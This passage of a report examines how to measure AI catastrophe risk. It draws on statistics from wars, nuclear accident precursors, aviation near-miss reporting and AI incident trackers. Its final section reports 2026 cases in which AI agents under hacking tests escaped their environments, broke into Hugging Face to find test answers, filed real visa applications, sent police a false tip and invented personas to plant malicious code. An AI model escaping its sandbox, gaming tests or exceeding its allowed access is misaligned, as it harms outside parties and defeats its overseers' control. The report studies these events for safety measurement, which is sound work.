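Yearly doubling is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. Nobody knows how quickly the danger from AI is growing, or whether safeguards are growing faster. But much slower growth also limits what a clean record can show. If the rate rises by 10 per cent a year, the entire past counts for only as much as 11 years at today's rate, and the bound never falls below 0.27 a year. At 1 per cent growth, it never falls below about 0.03. Even an endless clean record could show that today's rate is below 0.01 a year only if the rate were growing by less than about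 a third of a per cent a year.

If safeguards are reducing the hazard, past years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence that today's rate is low. If the rate halves every year, for example, four years without a catastrophe are equivalent to 15 years at today's rate, which lowers the upper bound on that rate to 0.2 per year. But an analyst who does this calculation has to assume the improvement that the target is supposed to measure.

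### The long peace

These judgements are hard even with a long record, as the debate about war shows. War deaths, like disaster losses, are heavy-tailed. There has been no world war since 1945, and scholars have argued for decades about whether this "long peace" reflects a lower risk of war or good luck.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested the luck explanation with 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Each had at least 1,000 battle deaths, and the Second World War had over 16 million. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. In his model, which goes back to the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, wars start at random and their sizes follow a power law, so very large wars are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Neither the rate of new wars nor the distribution of their sizes changes over time. The model fits the real wars well.

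Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 in 1823–1939, about one every 6.2 years, but only five in 1940–2003, about one every 12.8 years. He simulated alternative histories by keeping the real starting years and giving each war a size drawn at random from those of the 95 real wars. In 62.2 per cent of the simulations, there was a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. A peace like the one after 1940 is therefore quite likely even without any change in the underlying risk.

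That figure is the chance of finding such a peace somewhere in the 181 years. The chance that it would fall in 1940–2003 in particular is lower, about 15 per cent by a rough calculation from the average rate of 24 large wars in 181 years. The lower figure is more appropriate if there was a good reason, before looking at the data, to expect a change around 1940. It is still well above the 5 per cent threshold below which researchers usually rule out chance.

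Clauset also estimated how long the peace would have to last to count as a trend. He extended the post-war pattern into the future until 95 per cent of simulated histories had more large wars than the extended record. This took about 100 years from 2003, and only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all. His earlier paper gave a range of 100 to 140 years, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). In an interview with Nautilus, he said that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might make it possible to detect a trend sooner.

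Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record of 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came on average 93 years apart. At that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is 52 per cent. Adjusting past death tolls to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years and lowers the chance to 18 per cent. The records are poor, and some ancient tolls could be wrong by a factor of ten, but Cirillo and Taleb chose high thresholds because historians are unlikely to have missed the largest wars. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) advises waiting three times the average gap before claiming a decline, which is the rule of three again. For world wars, that means waiting about 300 years.

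### Studies that do find a change

Other researchers have found evidence that wars became less deadly. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) looked for a change point, a date at which the distribution of war sizes shifts. They used the same 95 wars as Clauset but compared the full range of sizes before and after each possible date. The most likely change point was 1950. Nygård told Science Norway that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as those before it.

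*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), however, reexamines the 1950 result and finds that 1939 and 1965 are also likely dates. That range includes the founding of the United Nations, the first nuclear weapons and the start of European integration, so even if the decline is real, governments could not tell from it which of these had worked.

*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) looks for changes without fixing their number in advance. In a first test on artificial data with one known change, most of the available methods failed to identify it correctly. The methods that did best found changes in the real data around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994. The changes around 1910 and 1950 suggest an unusually violent period between two calmer ones, in which case the long peace may partly be a return to normal.

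These findings conflict with Clauset's less than they seem to. Fagan and colleagues used the order in which wars occurred but not their dates, so they tested whether wars had become smaller, not whether they had become rarer. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, as long as the change was not dramatic. With only 95 wars, his test could easily miss a moderate improvement.

Whether war appears to have declined also depends on the denominator. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) studied 570 wars, including civil wars, and found a likely decline from 1947 onwards when deaths were divided by world population. Without that division, the average probability of a decline never exceeded 0.37. Clauset objects that world population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Deaths divided by population are a reasonable measure of an average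 person's risk of dying in a war, but a fall in that rate is weak evidence that wars themselves have become less likely or less destructive.

Prior beliefs can also enter the search for change points directly. *Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) presents a method that makes it harder to declare a change far from the dates an analyst expects, and applies it to combat deaths from 1816 to 2007. The method is useful when the analyst has good reasons for expecting those dates, but it partly builds in agreement between them and the result.

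Researchers have data on two centuries of wars and still disagree about whether the risk has fallen. They could not search for change points in AI catastrophes, because there are no events to compare by size.

### Catastrophes that leave no one to record them

Human extinction raises a further problem, which philosophers call an observation selection effect. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so anyone who checks the record will find none, whether the risk was high or low.

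If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 10 per cent chance of extinction every year, about 350 would still have people on them after ten years, and historians on all 350 would report no extinctions. If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, about 990 planets would survive, and their historians would report the same thing. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3 a year in both cases. Taleb and Cirillo's analysis of war leaves out this survivorship bias, and Taleb notes that including it would increase the estimated risk.

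Philosophers disagree about how much evidence the selection effect removes. Some argue that survival is evidence of low risk, because a randomly chosen planet is more likely to survive if its risk is low. Others argue that the historians could only have found themselves on a surviving planet, so they can infer nothing about the risk from their survival. For targets, the dispute matters mainly for extinction. A catastrophe that killed 10 per cent of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so the selection effect would be small.

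### What a clean record rules out

A record without catastrophes rules out high rates, provided the hazard has been roughly constant. If AI caused one catastrophe a year on average, the chance of four years without one would be only 1.8 per cent. At two a year, the chance would be about 1 in 3,000. Anyone who forecast those rates from 2022 onwards was almost certainly wrong, or has to explain why the danger rose only recently. The record is only weak evidence against a forecast of one catastrophe per decade, because at that rate four years without one would still have a 67 per cent chance.

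The same arithmetic shows which harms are common enough for a loss target. A period without events is good evidence of improvement only if the old rate would have produced at least about three in that time. For a ten-year target, that means a harm that used to happen at least once every three years or so. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a halving, takes many more events. If a harm used to happen about twice a year, or 20 times a decade, and governments knew that rate exactly, a standard test would detect a halving about four times in five.

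Serious failures of hospital or banking software might be frequent enough for governments to set loss targets for them. For catastrophes, governments need evidence from more frequent events, such as near misses.

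## How nuclear power and aviation learn from near misses

No accident has damaged the core of a US commercial reactor since 1979, when a stuck valve and confused operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. But every year some plants lose grid power, or their operators discover that a safety pump would not have started. In the summer of 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to work out how close such events come to damaging a core. Aviation authorities instead collect as many first-hand accounts of near misses as they can and look for hazards that nobody had noticed.

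### From an event report to a probability

US law requires nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions and departures from the terms of their licences. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance "virtually absolute" and attributes this to the NRC inspectors working at every plant and the severe penalties.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a government laboratory in Idaho reads each report and keeps only those with signs of serious trouble, such as a loss of outside power or a failed safety system. An analyst then runs a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions, which is often enough to rule an event out. The remaining events go through a detailed computer model of the plant. A second analyst and a manager check the result, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event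 that the NRC proposes to call a precursor.

Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The laboratory discarded 141 of them, and analysts judged nine of the other 24 to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, where a generator had failed but the plant had not filed a report. The total of ten includes one generator failure at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania that NRC counted twice, once for each reactor.

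The plant model lists the combinations of failures that would lead to core damage, with a probability for each failure. The analyst marks whatever failed in the real event as failed, leaves everything else at its usual failure probability, and recalculates. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid. The plant has two emergency generators, and each fails 2 per cent of the time. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core, but it fails 5 per cent of the time, and operators then have a 10 per cent chance of not restoring power soon enough. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is:

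0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million

If one generator was in pieces for maintenance when the storm arrived, its 0.02 becomes 1:

1 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 100 in a million

Neither storm harms anyone, and the plant's loss record would be the same after either one, but the second comes fifty times closer to causing an accident.

Sometimes nothing triggers the danger, as when a test reveals that a generator has been broken for three months. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

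Increase = (rate with the fault − normal rate) × time

If the fault raised the rate from 10 to 50 in a million per year, three months of it would add 10 in a million.

NRC calls an event a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor, which it reports to Congress, if its score is at least 1 in 1,000. For events that shut a reactor down, the precursor threshold can be higher than 1 in a million, because NRC uses the plant's own score for a standard serious fault, the lasting loss of its normal cooling. A transformer fire at Waterford in March 2024 scored 6 in a million but did not count as a precursor, because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million. A power loss at South Texas in July counted as a precursor with a score of 4 in a million. The number of precursors is therefore a less consistent measure than the scores.

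### Adding up the scores

Dividing the sum of the scores by the years of operation gives a rough accident rate:

Accident rate ≈ sum of conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years

Take an invented record of 940 reactor-years, about ten years' operation of a fleet like the 95 US reactors that NRC (2026) assessed for 2025. It contains 100 precursors that scored 0.00001 and five that scored 0.0001:

(100 × 0.00001 + 5 × 0.0001) ÷ 940 = 0.0015 ÷ 940 ≈ 0.0000016

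This is 1.6 in a million per reactor-year, or one core damage accident about every 6,600 years across the fleet. The five worst events make up a third of the total. The rule of three, applied to the same 940 reactor-years without core damage, gives an upper bound of about 3,200 in a million, which is 2,000 times the precursor estimate. Most of the information that precursors seem to add to a clean record comes from the failure rates in the model.

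There is a partial check against a real accident. NRC lists every significant precursor since 1969, leaving out Three Mile Island because the core there was actually damaged. Adding up the listed scores gives:

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 | 1.0 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.044 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.011 |
| 2000–2009 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 2010–2024 | 0 | 0 |

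On these scores, the events of 1969–1979 would have led to about one core damage accident on average, and the period had one. This match is encouraging but weak evidence for the scores, because a single accident is also compatible with an expected number several times higher or lower, and because, as Sattison explains, analysts took the failure rates for those years from the same years' operating records. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California account for 0.7 of the expected total.

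The early results also show that accident risk can fall without precursors becoming rarer. The programme's first estimate, for 1969–1979, was 2.3 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Its estimate for 1980–1981 was 0.16, although precursors were about as frequent as before. They had become less serious, partly because plants had added safeguards after Three Mile Island.

### Double counting and dependence on the model

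Adding the scores can count the same danger twice. For example, a plant might suffer core damage only if it loses grid power while its one generator is broken. If it loses power once every ten years on average and the generator is broken 1 per cent of the time, the expected number of accidents is 0.1 per century. Over that century, analysts would score ten power losses at 0.01 each, for a total of 0.1. They would also score the generator's outages, which add up to one year, at 0.1, the chance of a power loss during that year. The sum is 0.2, twice the true figure, because the score for each kind of precursor already includes the chance of the other.

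Double counting can also occur within a single score. The NRC's models assume that a generator is out for maintenance about 1.5 per cent of the time, or 32 hours in three months. If one generator was broken for three months and the other was in maintenance for 15 hours of that time, the model already allows for the overlap, so adding it separately would count it twice. If the overlap is much longer, as when one generator is broken for 15 days and the other is out for seven of them, the analyst has to calculate those seven days separately and remove the usual maintenance allowance from the other eight.

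The model is a larger source of error than the arithmetic. Early versions treated all reactors of a broad type as nearly identical. NRC added earthquakes to its scores for degraded conditions in 2018 and high winds in 2020. Most of its models still omit fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately. Analysts also cannot model every event. According to Sattison, the 1990 review found 28 precursors and another 53 events that might have been significant but could not practically be assessed.

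Human responses are especially hard to model. At Browns Ferry in 2010, a failed valve would have mattered most during a fire, when the plant's emergency procedures required operators to cut power to equipment. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) notes that these procedures raised the risk of the event by a factor of ten to a hundred.

An event with a low score can also hold important lessons. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and operators made the same mistake. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had written internal warnings, but these did not reach the operators in time. The NRC later scored the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000, the lowest score that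 counts as significant. The score may be fair, since the reactor was running at low power, but operators elsewhere needed to hear about this event more than any other on the list.

The same method could in principle score AI near misses, but it would need a model of how particular failures would lead to a catastrophe, and nobody has a comparably detailed one.

### What the ten-year trends can show

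NRC tests for trends over a moving ten-year window. It reports a p-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if the true rate had been constant. NRC treats a p-value of 0.05 or less as significant.

| Period | Precursors | Trend | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2018 | 138 | Falling | 0.002 |
| 1999–2018 | Not given | No significant trend | 0.08 |
| 2015–2024 | 74 | No significant trend | 0.6 |

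The programme recorded 74 precursors in 2015–2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. The number did not clearly change within that decade, which suggests that most of the recent fall came before it. The sum of the scores, adjusted for how long each fault lasted, showed no trend either (p = 0.7). Two events, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 per cent of the decade's total risk. Near misses can therefore be heavy-tailed too, even though plants have many more of them than accidents.

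The NRC also tested eight subgroups, such as generator failures, and found a trend in only one, a decline at boiling-water reactors (p = 0.05). This finding is weak because the NRC ran nine tests in all, which, if independent, would have about a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

The lack of any significant increase is not enough to support NRC's conclusion that plants' efforts to control risk are effective. A test on 74 events could easily miss a moderate increase, and the trend could also be flat if safeguards had stopped improving. For example, the ten-year test found nothing significant in precursors from generator failures, even though the 16 in 2022–2024 equaled the most in any three years.

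Comparisons over longer periods have a different weakness, because NRC has repeatedly changed its models and screening rules. Screening in the 1970s and 1980s usually left out failures of a single piece of equipment when a backup remained, so NRC now thinks its counts for those years are too low. Its simplified calculations before 1992 may have inflated some scores. Sattison concluded in 2004 that it would be inappropriate to draw overall risk trends from the reports. NRC is more confident that the fall since 1969 reflects real improvement, though it says precursor data should be only one input. NRC's view is more persuasive for the most serious events, because they have become so much rarer that changes in method are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

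These trends stop short of the latest year, since NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June 2026.

Inspectors can use precursors to decide where to look, even when there is no clear trend. *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Operating Experience*, by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, found that the NRC uses past failures effectively when it inspects emergency generators but should update its guidance.

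### Confidential reports in aviation

Airliners had 551 accidents worldwide from 2020 to 2024, and about 12 a year were fatal, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). Most airlines go years without a fatal crash, so they need another way to find out what might cause one.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

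The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a national reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, the US space agency, took over collecting the reports as a neutral party. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. Safety analysts read the reports, sometimes phone the reporter for more information, and alert the FAA or an airline to urgent hazards. They remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database.

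The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who file them. When it learns of a violation some other way, it may still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or people with another violation in the past five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

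This protection brings in accounts that an inspector would never hear, including what a tired pilot was thinking at the time. It also skews the sample, because pilots have a legal reason to report straying from an assigned altitude but only a sense of duty to report a confusing runway sign. NASA therefore warns that the database cannot show how common a problem is. A hundred reports of different runway mix-ups mean that at least a hundred happened, but the total could be 200 or 2,000, and the reports cannot show whether mix-ups are becoming more frequent.

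### Why more reports can mean fewer events

The number of reports depends on two things:

Reports = events × share reported

Suppose an airline has 100 near misses in a year and staff report 20 per cent of them, or 20. The next year, better training cuts near misses to 80, and a new confidentiality rule raises the reporting rate to 50 per cent. The airline now receives 40 reports, twice as many as the year before, even though near misses fell by a fifth.

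A government that set a target of fewer reports would count a rise in reporting as failure and a fall as success, even if reports fell because staff were afraid to make them. The compulsory nuclear system is less prone to this problem because inspectors would notice many unreported failures, but most voluntary schemes, including many for AI, have no comparable check.

One way to estimate the missing events is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many in a second catch have marks. Safety analysts can do the same with two separate lists of events, such as pilots' reports and radar records:

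Estimated total = events on list A × events on list B ÷ events on both

If list A contains 40 events, list B contains 30, and 12 appear on both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. This is because list A contains 12 of the 30 events on list B, or 40 per cent. If it also contains 40 per cent of all events, the total is 100. Together the lists contain 58 different events, so about 42 appear on neither. Because these numbers are small, the 95 per cent interval for the total is wide, from about 65 to 130.

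The method assumes that being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other. Serious events usually break this assumption because they are easier to notice. Suppose there are 50 serious events and 50 minor ones. List A includes 60 per cent of the serious events and 20 per cent of the minor ones, while list B includes 50 per cent and 10 per cent. The lists still contain 40 and 30 events, but they would share about 16, so the estimate would be 75 instead of 100.

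Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If analysts recognised only eight of the 12 shared events, the estimate would rise to 150. Confidential reporting makes this mistake more likely, because NASA removes details to protect reporters, and an analyst would need those details to match two accounts. An authority that wants both candid reports and a usable count should have someone match the events before removing the details.

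### Whether minor events predict major ones

Even a complete count of near misses is useful for a catastrophe target only if reducing near misses also makes catastrophes less likely. Heinrich's triangle is the best-known version of the idea that the two are linked. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would reduce large ones proportionally.

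The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check the numbers. But even if the ratio were accurate, it would not justify the conclusion. A factory could have 300 slips for every explosion, and new floor mats would prevent many slips without preventing any explosions. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. Investigators found that managers had relied on that rate as a sign of safety, although it was a poor indicator of leaks, overfilled tanks or failing alarms.

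Barnett and Wang compared large US airlines in the 1990s and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths. Fatal crashes were so rare that this could be chance, or safer airlines may have been more willing to report incidents.

The triangle has better support in mining. In 2018, Yorio and Moore examined 13 years of records from more than 25,000 US mining sites and found that sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. Miners often die from the same hazards that injure them, such as moving machinery and falling rock, so one would expect the idea to work there.

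Small events at nuclear plants are relevant to accident risk, but they don't occur in a fixed ratio to serious ones. Of the 169 precursors that analysts found for 1969–1979, 41, or about a quarter, are significant on the NRC's current list. None of the 74 in 2015–2024 was significant. Changes in the models and the screening explain part of the difference, but a ratio that can change this much is no basis for predicting major accidents from a count of minor ones. The precursor method doesn't need a fixed ratio, because analysts have to specify which further failures would turn each event into an accident. This requirement excludes events such as a person slipping in a plant's car park.

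### When a near miss makes people complacent

People do not always take a near miss as a warning. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to rate the manager of a fictional unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, escaped failure from a fault only by luck in another, and failed in a third. Participants rated the manager whose mission was saved by luck about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and well above the one whose mission failed.

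Dillon and Tinsley also had participants decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a possible dust storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, even though both groups had the same figures for the chance of damage. The danger apparently felt smaller to them. NASA's managers had made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Foam had broken off its fuel tank on many flights without disaster, and the managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem until it destroyed Columbia in 2003.

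Becoming more confident after a near miss is sometimes rational. If a backup generator starts as designed in fifty power cuts, that is good evidence that it works. But an escape that depended on the wind or the time of day does not justify the same confidence. Participants in the rover experiment already knew the probability of damage, so the earlier escapes should not have changed their decision.

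The way a near miss is described can also change how people respond to it. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley asked people about protecting a home against hurricanes. Participants who were told only that the house had escaped earlier storms became less cautious, but the effect weakened or reversed when the description made clear how close the house had come to damage. The choices were hypothetical and often made by students, and experienced engineers may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that a safety authority should publish near misses with a plain account of what failed and what was left to prevent the accident, such as "one generator failed and the other started", rather than reporting only that no damage occurred.

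## What AI incident records count and miss

No AI regulator receives event reports comparable to those US nuclear plants must file. The public record of AI failures comes mostly from journalists and volunteers who collect their stories. Since July 2026, AI companies have added accounts of what their models did during testing, after a break-in at another company made the subject hard to avoid.

### Three public trackers

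The AI Incident Database (AIID), which a non-profit group runs, records "harms or near harms" that involve AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors file reports of the same event under a single incident number. On 19 September 2026, the newest incident was number 1697 and the newest report was number 7977. If editors have skipped few numbers, each incident has between four and five reports on average.

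The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. The software searches news outlets that the OECD considers reputable and groups articles about the same event. It labels the event an incident if AI caused harm, or a hazard if AI plausibly could have.

The third tracker, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Risk Repository, reclassifies incidents from AIID. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the tracker's two classification schemes. One sorts incidents by cause, meaning whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. The other sorts them by type of harm, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. Because the MIT tracker takes its incidents from AIID, a rise in both counts as only one piece of evidence.

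AIID has been growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 109 new incident numbers from February to April 2026, or about 37 a month. From May to 19 September, editors added another 227, or about 49 a month.

### Why the total is a poor measure of harm

Both figures count incidents by when AIID added them, not when they happened, so a pace almost a third faster doesn't necessarily mean a worsening trend. In September 2026, AIID's editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest had made the news in 2022, and a 2024 knife attack in Zurich that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT's help. The pace therefore depends partly on how much time people spend looking through old news. AIID ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 paper from a Georgetown University research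 centre, described incident databases as dependent on volunteers and inconsistent donations.

An event also has to reach the news. In another September entry, an Australian doctor's AI note-taker wrongly recorded that a patient took illegal drugs. She noticed the error, and a broadcaster covered her story. Patients who never read their notes cannot complain about them, so such mistakes could be rare or very common.

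Definitions of an AI incident also differ. The Kansas case and incident 1697 both involve police officers who used licence-plate readers to track partners or rivals. Some people would call that an AI incident, and others would call it stalking with a police database. AIID accepts near harms, while the OECD reserves the word "incident" for actual harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers both actual and near harms, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. If one note-taking program made the same mistake in 500 medical records, editors could reasonably count one incident or 500.

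Each incident number also counts equally in the total, whether it refers to a false medical note or an attack on three children. AIID hosts several classification schemes because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same event differently. One of them, from CSET, separates tangible from intangible harm. But according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database. A count of serious incidents per year would therefore depend on which entries someone had labelled and which scheme they had used.

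Finally, none of the trackers divides its total by how much people use AI. Suppose that people used AI three times as much from May to September as they had from February to April. Incidents per use would then have fallen by more than half, even though the monthly count rose. Changes of that size are plausible for some products. Meta released Muse, a system for running AI agents, in September 2026, and it quickly passed four million users, as Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by browsing the web or running programs.)

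Company filings could be used to check news reports, since companies listed in the United States have to tell investors about serious risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and many of their statements were generic. A general warning that AI may make errors does not show a regulator whether the company's own AI has made any.

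Like pilots' confidential reports, the trackers are still useful because officials who read them will find kinds of harm that nobody had planned for, such as false entries in medical records.

### The breach of Hugging Face

A serious AI near miss in 2026 became public because its victim noticed it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken into part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identifies the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system that took many thousands of actions over a weekend. The system reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face detected the break-in through its own AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose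 model was responsible.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's security staff had also noticed unusual activity. The day before this announcement, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

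Incident databases have no obvious way to record this episode. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later found that the models had also used accounts on four other online services during the episode, so an editor could count one incident or five.

The Hugging Face breach was also both an incident and a near miss. It did damage, since the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but it was a near miss for catastrophe because capable hacking agents were loose on the internet for days and did limited harm. A set of targets that covers everyday harm and catastrophe could reasonably count the breach under both, as long as nobody adds the two totals together.

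OpenAI's technical report describes unexpected behaviour by its agents in May and again in early July, before the breach. These events resemble the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, which preceded the one at Three Mile Island. No public tracker could have recorded them at the time, because only OpenAI could see them.

OpenAI did let outsiders investigate. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July, so it does not include the behaviour in May.

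### What the companies found when they searched

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

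The number of cases Anthropic found depended on where it looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a test) but missed a group of tests that had also been online. A fourth case, from January, turned up in August when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

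Anthropic could truthfully report either three cases in 141,000 transcripts (one in 47,000) or four in 481 million (one in 120 million). The first rate is much closer to what a regulator needs because it covers hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The second comes from a wider search, in which a first scan for signs of internet access picked out only about 2 per cent of the transcripts for closer review. A rule for an AI indicator would have to specify in advance which transcripts to count in the denominator. Otherwise, a company could make its record look about 2,500 times better by including tests in which nothing could have gone wrong.

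The four cases were not independent either. They all occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built, so they may be closer to one mistake with four results.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a further set of cases on 4 August. It had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent of runs, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent. Digital Trends reports 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online personas to try to get malicious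 code into a real software project.

This is perhaps the most useful figure from the 2026 disclosures, because AISI knew how many runs there had been, what the model was supposed to do and which safeguards were off. But the figure describes one model on one kind of task without its usual safeguards, so it cannot be applied to the public's use of Claude.

On 9 October, Anthropic published a broader review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company's models had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

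The agencies gave details of two cases. A State Department official told reporters that an Anthropic model had filed one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website. None were processed (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Police in Philadelphia said that another model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

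The model sent the tip in July. Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay. The first visa application went undiscovered for even longer, about four months. A count published in August of AI incidents in the first half of 2026 would have missed that application. If incidents were counted by the date of discovery, a company that searched its old records carefully in the autumn would appear to have had more incidents that season. An AI indicator should therefore assign each event to the date it happened and leave the year's figure open to revision, much as disaster agencies revise old death tolls.

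### Whether the law would have counted the breach

Regulators in several places now require AI companies to report incidents, and the Hugging Face breach is a good test of their definitions.

| Rule | What makes an event count | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after loss of control or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | No, according to state officials |
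| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition | Presumably no |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Probably yes |
| OECD incident | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of rights | Probably yes |
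| OECD hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to such harm | Yes, if the damage was too slight for an incident |

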